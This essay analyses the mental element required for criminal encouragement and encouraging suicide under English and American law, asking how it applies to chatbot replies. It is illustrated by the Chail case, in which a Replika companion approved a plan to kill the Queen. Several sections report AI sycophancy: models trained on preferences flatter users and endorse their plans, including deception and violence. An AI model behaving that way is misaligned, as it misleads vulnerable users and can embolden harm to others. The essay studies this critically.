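# The intention requirement for encouragement and its fit with language models

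## Accessory liability and the problem chatbots pose for it

In England, the United States and many other places, a person who encourages someone else to commit a crime can be guilty of that crime himself, and a person who encourages a suicide can commit a separate offence. Words alone are enough. The guilty speaker differs from the careless or joking one mostly in his state of mind, because he meant to encourage the act or at least knew what he was encouraging. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text) now send people encouraging words too. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied with approval. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks that a human friend who sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But the system that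 produced them may intend nothing at all, and the people who build such systems usually know nothing of the particular conversation. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone behind the words has the state of mind the law requires.

### Principals and accessories

The principal in a crime does the forbidden act, or causes it, with the state of mind that the offence requires. An accessory encourages or helps the principal. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives an example in which two men approach a third, and one punches him while the other shouts encouragement. The man who punches is guilty of assault as principal, and the man who shouts is guilty of the same assault as an accessory, though he touched nobody. Under an Act of 1861, a court can punish the accessory as if he had thrown the punch.

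Encouragement means words or conduct that support, embolden or approve another person's decision to act. Lawyers often mention it together with assistance, which makes the act easier, such as by keeping watch, lending a car or supplying information. A chatbot can encourage or assist. The difference matters because information helps a criminal whatever its source intended, while encouragement works only by affecting the mind of the person who hears or reads it.

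To convict an accessory, a prosecutor has to prove a conduct element (actus reus) and a mental element (mens rea). The conduct element is fairly easy to satisfy. The prosecutor need not show that the encouragement changed anything, since when a crowd urges a man on, nobody can prove that one voice made the difference, and he may have ignored them all. The mental element is therefore the main limit on liability. The accessory must intend to encourage the crime and know the facts that make the principal's act criminal.

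In another of the Crown Prosecution Service's examples, one person encourages another to take a stranger's bicycle without permission and return it later, but the second person decides to keep it. The second person is guilty of theft, while the first is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking, because he never encouraged anybody to keep the bicycle. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court confirmed that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016) reported. Foreseeing that a companion might commit the crime is therefore only evidence of guilt.

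### The scale of mental states

"State of mind" covers several things, which lawyers rank by how blameworthy they are. The best-known ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt. The ranking has four grades, with strict liability below them. Imagine a roofer clearing broken tiles from a house beside a street where a neighbour has parked her car.

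- He acts with purpose if he throws a tile at the car because he wants to dent it. The damage is his "conscious object".
- He acts with knowledge if he throws the tiles straight down onto the spot where the car stands, because that is the quickest way to clear the roof. He would be glad if the car escaped, but he is aware that damage is practically certain.
- He is reckless if he tosses the tiles over the edge without looking, aware that people often park there. He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
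- He is negligent if he stacks loose tiles at the edge on a windy day and never gives the street a thought. He should have been aware of the risk, and his failure falls far below the care that a reasonable person would take.
- Strict liability needs no mental element at all. Speeding is the familiar example: in many places a driver whose speedometer has failed is guilty if he exceeds the limit, however sure he was that he was keeping to it.

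English lawyers divide the top of the scale a little differently. They use the term intention, which a jury may find where someone did not aim at a result but foresaw it as virtually certain, like the roofer who wanted only to clear the roof quickly. They call this oblique intention.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require that the person was aware of something, but negligence does not. It depends on how his conduct compares with what a reasonable person would have done, so a prosecutor can prove it without showing that anyone had a particular thought. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a higher grade of fault always satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

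A person can have different mental states about different parts of the same event. A man may choose his words on purpose, know what his friend is planning, and be only reckless about whether the friend will go through with it. Anyone describing the intention required for an offence of encouragement must therefore specify whether it concerns the speaking, the encouraging, or the crime itself.

Most formulations of accessory liability require a mental state near the top of the scale. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes the usual American rule for aiding and abetting as requiring that the defendant acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Knowing about the crime and going ahead anyway is generally not enough. A person who commits a crime himself can often be convicted on the basis of knowledge, or for some offences recklessness, so the law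 tends to require a higher mental state for the accessory, who is further from the harm.

### Why suicide has its own offences

An accessory's guilt derives from the principal's offence. The principal need not have been convicted, but there has to be a crime for the accessory to have encouraged. Where suicide is lawful, the person who takes his own life commits no crime, and whoever urged him to do it is accessory to nothing. (In these cases too the word "principal" is a convenient name for the person who acts, so long as one remembers that he has done nothing criminal.)

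English law once had no such gap. Lord Phillips set out the history in *R (on the application of Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009), a House of Lords case about a woman with multiple sclerosis whose husband was willing to help her travel abroad to die. Suicide used to be a felony, a kind of self-murder, and anyone who was present and encouraged it was guilty of murder, including the survivor of a suicide pact. Someone who encouraged it from a distance was an accessory in theory, but the courts could not try an accessory to a felony until they had convicted the principal, and the principal was dead. Parliament removed that obstacle in 1861. For the next hundred years, a person who had encouraged a suicide from a distance could stand trial for murder, although from 1957 the survivor of a pact faced only manslaughter.

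The first section of the *Suicide Act 1961* ended the crime of suicide. That change alone would also have freed people who encourage suicide from liability, so the second section made encouraging or assisting suicide a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. Lord Hope stressed in the House of Lords that the encourager's act is criminal in itself and does not derive from anyone else's wrongdoing. The encourager can therefore be guilty even if nobody dies by suicide or attempts it. Ireland's *Criminal Law (Suicide) Act, 1993* did much the same in a single section, which abolished the crime of suicide and made anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" a suicide guilty of an offence.

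The new offence kept the mental element. As now worded, the English Act requires both an act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and an intention to encourage or assist it. A prosecutor relying on a chatbot's words therefore faces the same difficulty over intention whether the user went on to attack someone else or to harm themselves.

### How a chatbot's reply comes about

Most of what determines a reply happens before the user types anything. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. (Lawyers at a 2023 workshop took "pretraining" to mean preparing the data beforehand, according to *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* by Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023).) The developer then trains the model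 on human preferences. People compare alternative replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of reply they chose. Once the service is running, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, followed by the conversation so far. From this text it computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This random selection is called sampling, and it is one reason why the same message can get an encouraging answer one day and a discouraging one the next.

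No person writes the sentence that the user reads, but several parties influence it. The developer chose the training data and decided how to tune the model, and if it also runs the service, it can monitor conversations. Another company may have built a product on a model it did not train, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. Just Security calls such a company an integrator and notes that it also has some control over the output and can see the exchanges. On companion and role-play services, someone may have created a persona, meaning a name, a character and a manner of speaking for the model to maintain. Sometimes the user creates it, as Chail did with his companion. The user's messages also become part of the text from which every later reply is computed, so after weeks of talk about a plan, the user has written much of the text behind an approving answer.

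### Sycophancy

Training on preferences can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth or the user's good, which bears directly on encouragement. Suppose a user says he is going to confront his brother over an old grievance, and a rater has to choose between a reply that asks whether this is wise and a warmer one that tells him he is brave. If raters pick the warmer reply even slightly more often than they should, training makes the model warmer in general, including in conversations about plans no rater considered.

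Cooper and colleagues usefully distinguish between an objective and a goal. The objective is the mathematical function that the developer uses in training, while the goal is what the developer wants from the model overall, which nobody can write down as a formula. A developer can turn raters' approval into an objective, but approval is only a rough proxy for the goal, which is presumably that the model should be of real use to people.

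Researchers had documented sycophancy before most of today's models existed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants, and found in the preference data that raters were more likely to favour a reply if it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had become too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared eleven models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often, even where the user mentioned deceiving or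 manipulating someone. Developers have since replaced many of those models, and a rate measured on requests for advice is weak evidence of how often a model would approve of a killing. But these findings do show that approval can be a standing tendency of a system rather than an accident of one conversation.

A sycophantic reply endorses a plan because training favoured endorsement, and on the simplest account no part of the system intends the plan to succeed. But developers have measured this tendency and written about it, so they can hardly say they were unaware of it.

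### Three answers

Three main proposals address what should happen when a model's encouragement would be a crime if it came from a person, but the model cannot be guilty.

Under the first approach, responsibility passes to the developer. The law still requires intention or knowledge, but a court looks for it in the company that trained the model or runs the service, by examining what its staff wanted, what they knew about the model's behaviour, and what they chose to do about it. Prosecutors are already considering this approach. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Florida's Attorney General has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

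The second is that no one is guilty of encouragement, because no one had the required state of mind, even though the words did harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of situation the responsibility gap in 2004. As Krook summarizes the argument, a machine that learns can behave in ways that its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, and society must then either do without the machine or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Some who accept that the gap exists think it is unjust to victims. Others could reply that criminal law has always left some harms unpunished because no one had a guilty mind.

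The third proposal is to change the mental element so that recklessness or negligence is enough when a machine produces the words. A court would then ask what risks the developer, or perhaps another company in the chain, knew or should have known about when it released the system to the public. Krook would go further in some cases and impose strict liability on developers for public harms and systemic risks. Civil courts have long worked with negligence, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a negligence claim to proceed against the company behind Character AI, a role-play service, in a suit brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide. Rinkerman notes that the judge decided only that the mother had adequately pleaded a duty of care, not whether her allegations were true.

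## What counts as encouragement

A very small act can be enough to count as encouragement. The usual illustration comes from *R v Giannetto*, the appeal of a man convicted of murdering his wife. The prosecution said that he had either killed her or encouraged someone else to, but could not say which. LCCSA's *R v Giannetto* (1996), a solicitors' association note, records the issue as whether a jury may convict in that state of uncertainty. It may, so the court had to consider how small an accessory's part can be. In the example the trial judge gave the jury, another man says he is going to kill the defendant's wife, and the defendant pats him on the back and says "oh goody", which would make the defendant guilty of murder. The Court of Appeal repeated the example without disapproval, and Lord Justice Kennedy added that any involvement would be enough, from mere encouragement upwards.

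"Oh goody" was a hypothetical that a judge made up for a jury, and nobody in the case said it, though Krook presents it as something the court found sufficient. Lawyers have still treated the hypothetical as a fair statement of English law since the case was reported in 1997.

An accessory can encourage an offence without speaking. The American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins entered Britain on condition that he took no work, paid or unpaid, and then played at a London theatre. Herbert Wilcox, who owned and edited a jazz magazine, went to the airport to cover his arrival, bought a ticket, attended the concert knowing that the performance was unlawful, and afterwards praised it in print. In *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951) the court upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting Hawkins's immigration offence. PastPaperHero's *Wilcox v. Jeffery*, a student summary, notes that there was no evidence that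 Wilcox either applauded or protested, although people tend to remember the case as one about applause. The ticket, his presence and the article counted against him. The article cannot have encouraged a concert that was already over, so presumably it mattered as evidence of why he had gone.

Being present at a crime is not enough to make someone an accessory. In *R v Clarkson* (1971) soldiers at a barracks in Germany heard a woman being raped, entered the room and stood watching. LawTeacher's *R v Clarkson; R v Carroll; R v Dodd* (2019) records no evidence that they took any physical part. The appeal court quashed their convictions for aiding and abetting. The Crown Prosecution Service takes the case to mean that an onlooker may in fact encourage an attacker without being an accessory, if he did not intend to encourage him. It tells prosecutors that accidental presence, friendship with the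 offender or membership of his gang will not support a charge without something more. A spectator at a pre-arranged fight has a weaker defence, because he chose to join a crowd that makes the fighters bolder.

Wilcox and the soldiers both went to a place where someone was committing an offence and watched without a word. Wilcox had paid to get in, but the more important difference is what a court could safely infer about why each was there.

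*Keeping Up Is Hard to Do*, a Canadian legal paper, finds that Canadian courts set no threshold for the kind of remark that can amount to encouragement, and concludes that context matters most.

### Reaching the principal and making a difference

Encouragement must reach the person who commits the crime. In July 2019 a gunman shot Kwasi Mensah-Ababio dead in a London park. Prosecutors said four men had followed him there, mistaking him for a member of a rival gang. In *R v Taalib Rowe & Ors*, the Court of Appeal's judgment in the case, Sharp (2022) quotes the trial judge's direction that the jury had to be sure any encouragement came to the gunman's attention before he fired the fatal shot. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, gives an example from an earlier appeal. A spectator who shouts from a large football crowd, some distance from an incident on the pitch, is not realistically an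 accessory to what the player does.

Unlike assistance, encouragement must reach the principal. Someone who leaves a ladder under the right window, for example, has assisted the burglar who climbs it, even if the burglar never learns who put it there. A chatbot's reply reaches the principal more reliably than most human remarks do, because he asked for it and is looking at the screen when it arrives.

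Alhassan Jalloh, one of the men convicted of murdering Mensah-Ababio, challenged the rule that encouragement need not make any difference. His barrister accepted that an accessory's words need not be the reason for the crime, but argued that they must contribute something to it. He relied on *R v Jogee*, in which the Supreme Court said that an accessory escapes liability if his words have "faded to the point of mere background" by the time of the crime. He reasoned that if words can fade, they must have had some causal effect beforehand.

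Sharp rejected this. Fading is an exception for encouragement that has ended, and the prosecution has nothing extra to prove in the ordinary case. Her judgment illustrates the exception with an example from 1672. Three men ride out to commit highway robbery, one turns off down another road and never rejoins the others, and the other two rob someone the same day. The third man's encouragement had ended by then, so he is no accomplice. Had he stayed, it would not have helped him to show that the others were determined enough to go ahead without his support. If someone urges a crime and the other person goes on to commit it, the courts think it fair to treat the person who urged it as having contributed.

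Jalloh's point was hypothetical, because his defence at trial had been that he took no part. The court dealt with the point briefly when refusing him permission to argue it, but the rule comes from the Supreme Court.

English law does not require proof that the encouragement induced the crime, but not every jurisdiction agrees. Hall Approved's *Commonwealth v. Pierce* reproduces a Pennsylvania murder case from 1970 in which the court adopted a textbook formula. Under that formula, the amount of encouragement is irrelevant, but the accessory must have given it to induce the crime, and it must have had that effect. A prosecutor using this formula against a chatbot's developer would have to show what the user would have done without the replies, which is hard when the user had been brooding on a plan for months.

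### Encouragement and its neighbours

Much of what friends say about a bad plan is not encouragement. Suppose Martin tells a friend that he is going to set fire to his former employer's van tonight. The friend might give any of these answers.

- Encouragement: "Do it, he's had this coming for years."
- Assistance: "Take my car, he'd recognise yours."
- Information: "He leaves the van behind the shop on Fridays."
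- Sympathy: "Anyone would be furious after the way he treated you."
- Agreement: "You're right, the man's a crook."
- Failure to dissuade: "Oh. Are you still coming on Saturday?"

Encouragement and assistance are separate routes to the same guilt. vLex's *Aiding and Abetting*, a Canadian text, notes that the two are distinct concepts and that either is enough for liability. They often come together, since a friend who lends his car also lets Martin know that he has someone behind him. The tip about Fridays is a form of assistance too, and Martin could have got it from a parking app. (The exchanges that Florida prosecutors are examining after the shooting at Florida State University are, as alleged, nearer to assistance than to encouragement.)

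Sympathy concerns Martin's feelings, and agreement concerns his opinion of his employer. Neither is about the fire, but listeners do not always keep these things apart. If Martin has spent ten minutes describing the grievance and then two describing the petrol, "you're right" could answer either, and he may well take it as answering both. A sycophantic model tends to produce sentences like this, which are warm and so general that the user can apply them to whichever part of his message he most wants endorsed.

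The friend who changes the subject commits no offence, because English law imposes no general duty to talk people out of crimes. An exception applies to someone with a right to control what the principal does, such as a car owner who sits in the passenger seat while another person drives his car dangerously. A chatbot has no such right over its user. But it is less likely than a friend to stay silent, because it normally answers every message. When it doesn't object to a plan, it has usually said something else, and someone then has to decide whether that reply was approval.

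### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

The Chail case shows how mixed such a conversation can be. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews the evidence at length. Chail was nineteen at the time. He later told a psychiatrist that he had formed his plan to kill the Queen early in 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards partly to get near the royal family, and he bought a crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app on which users create a companion to talk to, until 2 December. He named his companion Sarai.

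On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person. On 11 December Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On 17 December he named his target, saying he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

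The following day he suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming. It replied that it was entirely a robot, and a day later it said their love was real. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

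The sentencing remarks mostly summarise these exchanges and omit Sarai's most quoted lines. In two that Krook quotes, Sarai answered "I'm impressed" when Chail said he was an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he said he planned to kill the Queen. Krook's account needs some care, since it wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. A police officer found Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle shortly after eight on Christmas morning, masked and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, dropped the weapon when told to, and gave himself up.

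Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have influenced Chail. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said that because Chail was lonely and suicidal, he would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to have given him. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but he too thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

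Hilliard reported both opinions and adopted neither as a finding. He found that by Christmas Day Chail had become psychotic, that he had the delusion that he was speaking to an angel through the app, and that his expectation of a reunion with Sarai after death was a significant part of his state of mind. But Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before his illness and before Sarai, so he still bore significant responsibility. Krook therefore goes too far in writing that the judge found the chatbot's encouraging words to be part of the reason for the crime. The clearest effect the judge did attribute to Sarai's words was that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live.

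Chail was the only defendant, so nobody was held responsible for Sarai's side of the conversation. He had pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence. He was to start his sentence in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, and stay there until he was well enough for prison. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, later cited the case in an annual report that warned how hard it is to hold machines and their creators legally liable, according to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*.

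If a human friend had written Sarai's messages, the prosecution would have had little trouble proving the conduct element. The reassurance of 22 December reached Chail after he had named his target, and it expressed approval of a change of timing three days before he acted. He already had the crossbow and had been planning for most of a year, but under English law that would not be a defence for the friend. The message about living would not cancel the later ones either. The friend's barrister would certainly use it to argue that the friend had never wanted the attack to happen, but that argument concerns the friend's state of mind rather than the conduct element.

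### Two senses of the word

Whether Sarai encouraged Chail depends partly on what "encourage" means. In his lectures *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, the illocutionary act, from what he brings about by saying it, the perlocutionary act. In one of his examples, a man says "Shoot her!" He urges his hearer to shoot, and may also persuade him to. The urging is complete once the hearer understands the words, even if he ignores them, but persuasion also requires that they convince him to shoot.

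Most verbs of this kind describe only an effect or only an intentional act, but "encourage" can describe either. When people say that good weather encouraged them to walk to work, they are describing an effect, which no one had to intend. When they say that a teacher encouraged a pupil to apply to university, they normally mean that the teacher urged her to, which can be true even if she never applied. "Urge" describes only the intentional act, so people don't say that the weather urged them to walk, except as a joke.

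In the effect sense, almost anything can encourage a crime. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, recalls that John Hinckley shot President Reagan to impress an actress from *Taxi Driver*, and that Charles Manson found a hidden message in a Beatles song. A law against encouragement in this sense would cover film directors and songwriters who had never heard of the men they inspired.

This is one reason for thinking that intention is part of the idea of encouraging someone. The English rule on causation is another. If words that the principal ignored can still be encouragement, their effect cannot be what makes them encouragement. Something about the speaker's act must do so, and the obvious candidate is that he meant to back the plan. A further example is a woman in a café who says over the phone to her sister, who wants to resign from her job, "Go on, do it, you'll feel so much better."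 A man at the next table, who has been wondering whether to attack his neighbour, takes this as a sign and is emboldened. It seems plain that the woman encouraged only her sister, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what she meant to do.

One could still say that the woman in the overheard phone call was not addressing the man or talking about his plan, and an outsider could see both facts. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, answers the user's own message and concerns the plan he has just described. Allen similarly notes that a film is the same for everyone who watches it, while a chatbot's contribution develops in response to the particular user and can come to mirror him. Sarai's reassurance was addressed to Chail in every way that an observer could check.

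There is also a legal objection to defining encouragement as intentional. Prosecutors read *Clarkson* as allowing that a man may in fact encourage a rapist without intending to, which would be a contradiction under that definition. The *Suicide Act 1961* also has a separate requirement of intention, which would add little if encouragement already included it.

Austin's work partly supports this view. He insisted that a man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised, because a private reservation does not undo a public act. Similarly, a man who tells a friend planning a crime "go on, I'm behind you", while secretly hoping that the friend will lose his nerve, has still encouraged him. But this shows only that the speaker need not want the crime to happen. He still meant his friend to take the words as support, and the example does not show that he could have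 encouraged anyone without that intention.

People urge, egg on and give their blessing on purpose, so the argument for including intention is partly right. But making intention part of the conduct element would settle the dispute about chatbots before anyone had examined it. If only a speaker who means to encourage can encourage, and a model intends nothing, then Sarai did not encourage Chail, and a court has nothing to trace to the developer or anyone else. It seems better to call words encouragement when they reach a person and support his decision to act, and to ask separately whether anyone intended that. On this definition Sarai's messages did encourage Chail, and it remains open whether anyone encouraged him on purpose, as a friend might have.

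### What the mental element has to do

Because so little conduct is required, liability depends mostly on state of mind. Suppose an acquaintance tells each of three husbands that he is going to kill the husband's wife, and each replies "oh goody". The first thinks it is a tasteless joke and jokes back. The second believes the man and is being bitterly sarcastic, assuming that nobody could take the reply literally. The third believes him and is delighted. If the acquaintance then commits the murder, all three husbands have said the same words, and none of them can avoid liability by showing that the words made no difference. Only the third is an accessory, and he differs from the others only in what he believed and intended.

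People like the first two are common. Colleagues nod along to rants they have half heard, and relatives say "good for you" to end a conversation. The conduct element can cover all of them because a court must then consider what each person meant. A model trained to be agreeable makes many such remarks, and some of them will reach people who are planning something terrible.

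## What the encourager must intend or know

The delighted husband who says "oh goody" means to encourage the killing and also wants it to happen, so his guilt doesn't depend on which of the two is required. But a speaker may mean to embolden someone without caring whether the crime takes place, or may want the crime without meaning to embolden anyone. Whether that speaker "intended it" depends on whether "it" means the encouragement or the crime.

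### Three questions about one remark

A court considering an encouraging remark can ask whether the speaker intended to encourage, whether he intended the principal to commit the crime, and whether he knew the facts that made it a crime. Judges often treat these as a single question because the answers are usually the same. Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court judgment that restated the English law, noted that many earlier judges had spoken simply of an intention to commit the crime. That wording is accurate enough when the accessory wants the crime committed, but accessories don't always want that.

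An undercover police officer who urges a burglar on, planning to arrest him at the window, fully intends to encourage him and equally intends the burglary to fail. Hughes and Toulson give another example, a man who supplies a weapon to someone with no lawful use for it. The supplier intends to give the other man the means to commit a crime, but has no further interest in what he does or whether he uses the weapon at all.

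A person can also want a crime to happen without intending to encourage it. Suppose a man who would be glad to see his uncle dead meets his cousin, believes the cousin is on the way to a job interview, and wishes him luck. The cousin is actually on the way to kill the uncle, and takes the words as approval. The man gets what he wanted, and his words may have helped, but he is not an accessory to the killing because he never intended to encourage one.

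*Johnson v Youden* (1950) was decided on the third question. A builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum and took the extra money from the buyer in advance. Magistrates convicted two partners in the firm of solicitors that handled the sale. A higher court quashed the convictions because the partners, although they meant to help the builder sell the house, did not know about the extra £250, which made the sale a crime. A solicitor who knew about the payment could not have used ignorance of the price limit as a defence.

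### Foresight and intention in *R v Jogee*

In June 2011 Jogee and his friend Hirsi went back to a house in Leicester where they had already caused trouble that night. Hirsi went in, took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed a man to death. Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to the man. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi and had realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm.

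That was a correct statement of the law at the time. In *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985) the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, had held that someone who joins in one crime, foreseeing that his companion may commit another, is guilty of the second crime too. English courts followed this rule until Hughes and Toulson abandoned it. They thought earlier judges had wrongly equated foresight with intention, when foresight is only evidence of it. A jury that is sure a man foresaw the stabbing may infer that he intended to encourage it, but it does not have to.

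Under the restated rule, the accessory must intend to encourage or assist the crime and must know any existing facts necessary for it to be criminal. If the crime requires a particular intent, he must intend to encourage the principal to act with that intent. He need not positively intend that the principal commit the crime. The weapon supplier is therefore an accessory if the other man uses the weapon for a crime of the kind the supplier had in mind.

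The judgment also separates intention from desire. Armed robbers no doubt hope that they will not have to fire, but a jury may still find that they all intended to shoot if anyone resisted. The accessory also does not have to know exactly what the principal will do. In *Maxwell* (1978), a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in the car were going to attack the inn, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. This knowledge was enough because the bombing that followed was within the range of crimes he had meant to help with.

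The requirement stays the same when the principal's crime needs no mental element, so an accessory must know the facts even if the principal need not. For example, a driver with a broken speedometer can be guilty of speeding without knowing his speed, but a passenger who urged him on while misled by the same speedometer would not be guilty.

English law sets a lower standard when somebody dies. A person who encourages an assault without intending serious injury is guilty of manslaughter if the victim dies and sober and reasonable people would have realised that the assault carried a risk of some harm. He must have intended to encourage the assault, but he need not have foreseen the risk himself, so the standard for the death itself is close to negligence. Jogee's barrister argued that Jogee was not guilty even of manslaughter, and the court called the argument hopeless.

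### Encouraging a crime that may never happen

Jogee could be an accessory only because somebody committed the crime, but Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* applies whether or not anyone does. It replaced the common-law offence of incitement with three new offences.

- Under section 44, a person is guilty if he does an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist its commission.
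- Under section 45, he is guilty if he does such an act believing that someone will commit the offence and that his act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 covers the person who believes that one or more of several offences will follow, without any belief as to which, and that his act will encourage or assist one or more of them.

Under section 44, courts may not find that a person intended to encourage an offence "merely because such encouragement or assistance was a foreseeable consequence of his act". Strictly, a consequence is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have foreseen it, whether or not the speaker did. The government's explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* go further than the section's words and treat the speaker's actual foresight as insufficient too. Hughes and Toulson read the section in the same way. It is less clear whether a speaker has the required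 intention if he is virtually certain that his words will embolden the other person but has a different aim. Elsewhere in English criminal law, a jury could find oblique intention on those facts.

The doubt rarely matters, because section 45 requires no intention to encourage. Belief is enough, but suspicion is not. The belief can be conditional, as when a man believes that his friend will attack a shopkeeper if the shopkeeper is alone. The maximum sentence is the same as under section 44, which requires intention.

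Section 47 makes recklessness enough for some elements of the offence. Suppose a woman urges her brother to drive away in a car, aware that it may not be his and not caring whether he honestly believes that it is. She intends him to take the car, but she is only reckless about whose it is and whether he would be acting dishonestly, and that is enough under section 47. On the third question, then, a prosecutor has less to prove under the Act than under *Jogee*. However, section 50 gives defendants a defence if they can prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances as they knew them or reasonably believed them to be. The court considers, among other things, how serious the offence was and what purpose or authority the defendant claims to have had, which should protect the undercover officer.

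The drafting has drawn criticism. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called these offences "tortuous", echoing a Court of Appeal judgment of the same year.

### Suicide and serious self-harm

Section 2 of the *Suicide Act 1961* has no equivalent of section 45, so a person who knows that someone is contemplating suicide and that his own words may affect the decision is guilty only if he also intended them to encourage or assist suicide. Section 2 also lacks the warning about foreseeable consequences in section 44, so the ordinary English rules on intention, including oblique intention, presumably apply.

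In other respects the offence is wide. The defendant need not have had a particular person in mind or known who would read what he wrote, so posting a message to strangers can be an offence. Threats and other pressure count as encouragement. Someone who arranges for another person to do the encouraging is liable as if he had done it himself. But a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who can refuse it on compassionate grounds even when the intention is plain.

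Section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, follows the same pattern for serious self-harm, which in England means self-harm amounting to grievous bodily harm. The prosecution must prove that the defendant's communication or similar act was capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and that the defendant intended it to do so. The harm need not occur, and the maximum sentence is five years. A person who forwards a chatbot's reply with the necessary intention could commit the offence, because it does not matter who composed the message. The section does not treat the provider of an internet service as the sender of what passes through it.

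Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which repeals section 184 and replaces it with an offence that covers any act. Section 184 covers only communicating and handing over material or stored data. The change takes effect on dates set by ministers or, in Northern Ireland, by the Department of Justice. The new provision protects an internet provider that has only carried the message. This suits a company that passes on other people's messages better than one whose own model writes them.

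The intention requirement remains unchanged. In the House of Lords in March 2026, a minister described it as one of the offence's two safeguards, along with the requirement that the act be capable of encouraging or assisting (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister added that police and prosecutors were already actively using section 184, and that the government knew of no case involving therapeutic support in which prosecutors had struggled to decide whether to charge.

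### The American preference for purpose

The classic American statement of the intention requirement comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes in the Bronx to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. The police caught Dorsey trying to pass them. Prosecutors argued that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes because he must have realised that Regno might sell them on. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, writing that an accessory must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about and must "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni did not meet this test because he had been paid and had no reason to care what Dorsey did.

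Hand thus combined the first two questions, which English courts treat separately. Under his test, the supplier who doesn't care whether anyone uses his weapon is not an accessory, because he seeks only the sale. American courts have argued about indifferent suppliers ever since, in cases from *People v. Lauria* to *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

The Model Penal Code follows Hand's view. An early draft would have made knowledge sufficient for someone who gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute rejected that provision. Under section 2.06, an accomplice must act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence, and must solicit it, aid it, or fail in a legal duty to prevent it. That section does not mention encouragement, but section 5.02 does. It makes a person guilty of solicitation if, with the same purpose, he commands, encourages or requests another to engage in specific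 conduct that would be a crime. Because the encouragement must concern specific conduct, praising burglary in general is not solicitation.

Like English law, the Code relaxes its purpose requirement for the results of the encouraged conduct. If a passenger urges a driver to race and the car kills a pedestrian, the passenger must have had the purpose of promoting the racing, but to be liable for the death he needs only the mental state that the homicide offence requires of the driver, which may be recklessness or negligence.

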